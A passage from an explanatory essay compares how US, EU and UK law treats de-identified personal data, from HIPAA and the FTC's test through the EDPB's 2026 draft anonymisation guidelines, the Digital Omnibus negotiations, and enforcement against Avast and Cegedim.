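Once a file has passed by either route, HIPAA no longer applies to it and does not stop the recipient from reselling it or identifying the patients. Since 2021, California has banned most re-identification of such patient records and required contracts for their sale to include the ban.

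HIPAA also has an option closer to what Narayanan and colleagues recommend for scientific data. A hospital can share a "limited data set" for research, public health or running health services. This data set leaves out names but keeps full dates and ZIP codes. Recipients must sign an agreement not to identify or contact patients, and HIPAA still protects the records.

### The FTC's three conditions

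HIPAA does not cover most of the companies that hold data about Americans, such as search engines and data brokers. In 2012 the FTC proposed a test for them, which Rubinstein and Hartzog quote. A company's data falls outside the FTC's privacy framework if the company does three things:

1. It takes reasonable measures to de-identify the data.
2. It publicly promises not to try to re-identify it.
3. It forbids recipients, by contract, to try.

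The test is not a binding regulation, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking a public promise. California, Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and other states have since written versions of the test into their privacy laws. If data meets the conditions, consumers lose most of their rights over it, such as the right to have a company delete it. Virginia also requires companies to reasonably monitor whether recipients keep to their contracts.

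The contract condition makes open publication difficult, because a company that puts a file on its website usually has no agreement with the people who download it. In this respect the test favours a limited audience, as the precautionary approach does. But a company can meet the first condition with ad hoc methods, and it does not have to explain why it needs to share the data. If a customer suspects that the measures were inadequate, a regulator has to investigate and prove that they were.

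### The Justice Department's ban

The US Department of Justice took a different approach in a rule that came into force in April 2025. It limits the transfer of Americans' data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. American companies may not knowingly sell bulk data about Americans' health, finances, movements, bodies or genes to these countries, or to firms and people connected with them. The definition of bulk data applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

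Data counts as bulk once it covers the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. A broker with nameless location traces from 5,000 American phones may sell them to a marketing company in Ohio if it meets the conditions of the relevant state laws, but it may not sell them to a company in Shanghai, however carefully it has treated them and whatever an expert estimates the risk to be.

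De-identification still matters when a company hires staff or suppliers connected with these countries, which it may do if it follows federal security requirements. These include masking and encrypting the data, and differential privacy is one of the available methods. The department also exempts some activities, including federally funded research and certain clinical trials.

This is stricter than the precaution Narayanan and colleagues proposed, because no justification is enough to permit sales to these countries without an exemption or a licence. The presidential order behind the rule cited a risk they would recognise, that a country with access to other large datasets may be able to identify people in datasets without names. That reason is convincing when the recipient is a foreign intelligence service, which has money, other data and a motive, but it would be much less convincing for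 a university that wants to study asthma.

### Regulating release in the same way as data security

Rubinstein and Hartzog argue that lawmakers should regulate how organisations release data and stop asking whether a file is anonymous. Data-security law already takes a similar approach to how organisations protect data from thieves. A company that suffers a breach has not necessarily broken that law, but it has to show that it assessed the risks beforehand, took reasonable precautions and responded properly afterward.

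They name seven factors that should determine how much protection a release needs. For a hospital's records, these might work as follows:

| Factor | Points to less protection | Points to more protection |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A few columns about one visit | Years of claims for each patient |
| Sensitivity | Broken bones | HIV tests |
| Recipient | A university hospital | Anyone with a web browser |
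| Use | Counting beds | Setting insurance prices |
| Treatment of the data | Differentially private counts | Deleted names |
| Access controls | A locked research room | A download link |
| Consent and expectations | Patients volunteered for research | Patients were never told |

They agree with the formalists that risk estimates cannot account for data that appears later or for better methods of attack. They would also largely give up the words "anonymous" and "anonymization", which they consider misleading and often deceptive, and would make deceptive claims about de-identification illegal. They agree with the pragmatists that nearly every exchange of data carries some risk and that the law should tolerate some harm. They approve of the FTC's test as a start, but want it to cover techniques other than de-identification, such as query services and secure rooms.

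Their proposal is easier to enforce than a rule based on outcomes, because a regulator can check whether a hospital considered releasing data to a smaller audience but not whether somebody will identify a patient in 2040. The proposal also leaves less room for the dispute over whether a risk is 0.84 or 12.5 percent, since the hospital would need more protection for detailed claims in either case.

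The law tolerates some security breaches because hospitals must keep records to treat patients, and because thieves cause the breaches. Hospitals choose to publish data, so there is less reason to excuse the harm that follows, which weakens the comparison with data security. Rubinstein and Hartzog also expect industry to develop the standards that define "reasonable" protection. Custodians already choose values of epsilon and risk thresholds partly based on what others have done, and a legal standard built on industry practice could make those choices binding. Microsoft and the Future of Privacy Forum supported Rubinstein and Hartzog's research, although the two state that the views are their own.

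### "Means reasonably likely" in Europe

The GDPR treats data as personal if it relates to someone whom the holder or another person could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". It does not list details to remove. Deciding which means are reasonably likely requires considering the cost and time needed to identify someone, current technology and foreseeable developments. The text does not specify how far other people's ability to identify someone should affect whether the data counts as personal for its holder.

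In 2014, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, Europe's national regulators issued a joint opinion that took a strict view of anonymity. It set three tests: whether anyone could single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer facts about someone with significant probability. The regulators accepted that some risk always remains, but wrote that individual records stripped of names are still personal data if the data holder gives them to someone else and keeps the originals. Under that reading, a hospital could hardly ever share anonymous records of individual patients, because it has to keep its own files.

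The EU's Court of Justice took up the question in 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had sued his government because its websites stored the IP addresses of their visitors. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and Breyer's changed from time to time. The Court reasoned roughly like this:

1. The government could not tell from the number alone who the visitor was.
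2. Breyer's internet provider could, because it knew which customer had used the number at the time.
3. After a cyberattack, German law appeared to give the government a way to obtain the name through the authorities.
4. If so, it had means that it was reasonably likely to use, and the number was personal data in its hands.

The Court added that a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. The Breyer judgment made many numbers personal data even though they name no one, but it also implied that their status could depend on who holds them.

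The Court confirmed this in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had wound up a Spanish bank and asked its former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

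The Court held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not necessarily personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify who wrote them. The SRB still had to inform people, because that duty depends on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments.

### A hospital and a research institute

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, apply the judgment. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls the approach "relative" and says the final version should replace the 2014 opinion.

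Suppose a hospital replaces the names in 5,000 patient records with random codes, keeps the list matching codes to names, and sends the records to an independent research institute. The institute cannot get the list, and the other details are too vague to identify anyone. Under the draft, the records are still personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the institute. The institute can therefore analyse them without following the GDPR, and patients cannot ask it to delete theirs. The hospital still needs a lawful basis for sending the records, and if it collected the data from the patients, it must tell them who will receive it.

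Small changes to this arrangement would make the records personal data for the institute as well:

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The institute works on the hospital's instructions | The hospital controls the work, so its knowledge counts |
| The institute could easily hire a firm to identify patients | The firm's abilities count as the institute's own |
| The institute is likely to pass the records to a company that may be able to identify patients | The company's abilities count too |
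| Forty patients have rare illnesses that make them easy to find | The treatment has to work for everyone, unless the institute handles those 40 records separately |

A contract forbidding the institute to identify patients would help less than it would under the FTC's test. The EDPB accepts a contract only as an addition to technical protection, not as the equivalent of a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. The rule about the 40 patients is also stricter than El Emam's practice with the Heritage data, where 0.8 percent of patients could exceed the risk threshold.

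The EDPB also warns data holders not to rely on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident. But Ontario's method lowers the estimated probability of an attack when the recipient has little motivation. The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes neighbours, investigative journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, although data holders need not consider all of them in every case.

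One of its examples considers hackers as well as the intended recipient. A media company gives data to a public authority that has no lawful way of identifying the people in it. But hackers might intercept the data and break into the company's badly protected servers for the information they need to identify people. The data would be anonymous for the authority but not for the hackers, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again whether the data is anonymous.

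A holder can choose between two ways of testing a file. The contextual approach considers what each recipient could do. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients, so it may classify data as personal when the law would not, but it gives more confidence in a finding that data is anonymous. Both use revised versions of the three tests from 2014. A file counts as anonymous if it passes all of them. Otherwise it needs further analysis, particularly of whether someone could single out individuals.

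Under the draft, the likelihood that someone will identify a person must be "insignificant" but need not be zero. The data becomes personal again if that likelihood later rises too far, so the EDPB recommends regular reassessment, as Ontario's guidelines do.

The draft standard is risk-based in principle, but it often treats data as personal when there is doubt. For example, if the institute is likely to pass the records on, they count as personal unless the institute can rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying patients. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) also describes the EDPB as still cautious, but considers the new framework more practical. The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

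The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, as Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) describes in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*. The draft treated coded records as personal data if the holder or anyone else could reasonably combine them with the key. The Court's judgment that September gave more weight to the particular holder's position. The EDPB was still revising the draft in February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

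### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR's definition after it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published new anonymisation guidance in March 2025, six months before the SRB judgment. The ICO had already concluded that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. It describes identifiability as a spectrum and considers data anonymous when the chance of identifying someone is sufficiently remote.

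The ICO recommends the "motivated intruder" test, which assumes that somebody wants to identify the people in the data and so avoids guesses about motive. But this intruder obeys the law and has no specialist skills, unlike some of the attackers on the EDPB's list, so a file could count as anonymous in the UK but not in the EU. The ICO also expects stronger protection for data released openly than for data that stays within a limited group.

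Since 2018 British law, unlike the GDPR, has made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people without the consent of the organisation that de-identified the data. Researchers who test whether the de-identification works have a defence if they meet certain conditions, including reporting what they find. Like the penalty Yakowitz proposed, the law can only deter people who think they might be caught.

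### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) gives the full wording, which made three points:

- Information is not personal data for everyone merely because somebody can identify the person.
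- It is not personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.
- It does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

The statement about later recipients went furthest. If the research institute planned to sell its coded records to a data broker that could attach names to them, the records would be personal data for the institute too under the EDPB's draft guidelines. Under the Commission's wording, the institute could argue that they were not, although the GDPR would apply to the broker once it had them. That wording would give sellers a reason not to find out whether their customers could identify the people in the records.

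In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition, arguing in *Digital Omnibus* that it went beyond the Court's judgments and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to a second proposal that would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data falls outside the law.

The National Law Review article argued that the regulators had read the SRB judgment too narrowly. It conceded that the sentence about later recipients could cause uncertainty, but saw this as a drafting problem. It also accepted part of the regulators' criticism, agreeing that a company that tracks a browser by a permanent number can treat the user differently without learning a name, and that a definition focused on identification might miss this.

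Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, removed both proposals from their draft that same month. The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the change in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), while D9+ business federations (2026) from 11 countries warned that it would undermine the simplification they had hoped for. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council of the EU note from April, reports that most governments wanted to keep the existing definition. The note proposed a new article that would move the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's explanatory introduction into its binding text. It would also have the EDPB give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

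Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objected that the regulators would then define the limits of their own power. His organisation, the International Center for Law & Economics, had supported the Commission's version. He has a point about accountability. An EU court dismissed Meta's challenge to an earlier EDPB opinion on the ground that such opinions are not binding, though Meta has appealed. But the Commission would not have been neutral either, since it presented the package as a way to help business and stimulate competitiveness.

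The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added provisions on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl describes the Commission's original plan as a way to let AI companies train on pseudonymised data without people's consent. The Council would still let companies train on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", but people would have a right to object.

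The Council cannot begin final negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed its position, which Rudl reported was due in February 2027. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in the Parliament had stopped because of a dispute within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing definition, as interpreted by the Court, therefore remained in force.

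### Which rules are precautionary

The rules differ most when nobody can say how large the risk is, for example when an organisation wants to share detailed records without names and experts disagree about whether anyone could identify the people in them.

| Rule | What the organisation has to show | Likely result when the experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's list | It removed the listed details and knows of no way to identify a patient | It may publish |
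| HIPAA's expert route | An expert found the risk very small | It may publish if it finds an expert who agrees |
| The FTC's test | It took reasonable measures and has a promise and contracts in place | It may share under contract |
| The Justice Department's rule | That an exemption or licence applies | It may not sell to the listed countries |
| The EU's 2014 opinion | Nobody can single out, link or infer | The data is personal |
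| The EDPB's 2026 draft | The risk is insignificant for each relevant holder | The data is probably personal |

HIPAA's list is the least precautionary, because it allows release when the risk from anything outside the list is uncertain. The Justice Department's ban and the 2014 opinion are the most precautionary. The ban stops the sale, but in Europe an organisation may still share personal data if it has a lawful basis, limits the data to what the purpose requires and protects it. Narayanan and colleagues wanted something close to this when they advised lawmakers to stop exempting records without names from privacy rules. Strict classification can therefore still let a hospital work with a university, although it adds paperwork and makes open publication very difficult.

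None of these rules requires an organisation to consider whether releasing the data to a smaller audience would be worthwhile, which is the main duty in the 2015 proposal. The GDPR comes closest, because it requires holders of personal data to limit both the data and who can see it, but this duty does not apply to data that counts as anonymous.

### What enforcement shows

Regulators have mostly acted against crude de-identification. The software company Avast collected its customers' browsing histories and sold them through its subsidiary Jumpshot, while assuring people that it shared only anonymous data. According to the FTC, each history included a unique browser identifier, the websites visited and the exact times of the visits. Some contracts did not forbid buyers from identifying people, and others left buyers ways to combine the histories with other data.

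In 2024 the FTC made Avast pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising. The same year, the Czech regulator fined Avast 351 million koruna, or nearly €14 million. The FTC based its case on the company's false promises, while the Czech regulator acted because the data was personal. Avast had closed Jumpshot, which sold the data, in 2020 after journalists exposed the sales, so both penalties came too late to keep the browsing histories from buyers.

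The French regulator found a similar fault at Cegedim Santé, which supplies software to doctors. The company collected patients' records from some of these doctors for studies, and gave each patient of a doctor a permanent code. The records included the year of birth, diagnoses, prescriptions and sick leave. In 2024 the regulator concluded that the data was pseudonymised rather than anonymous, because the code let someone follow a patient over time and perhaps identify them. It fined the company €800,000.

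Like the published attacks, these cases provide little evidence about carefully de-identified data. Regulators usually find even the most poorly de-identified files only through a journalist, a complaint or an inspection.

Patients have had less success when they go to court themselves. The University of Chicago gave Google hospital records that lacked names but kept doctors' notes and the dates of visits, under a contract that forbade Google to identify anyone. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019 and argued that Google could identify him by combining the dates with its users' location data. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he relied on contract and privacy claims. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because he had not alleged that Google had tried to identify him. Only Google could know whether anyone there had tried, and the case ended before it had to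 produce any evidence.
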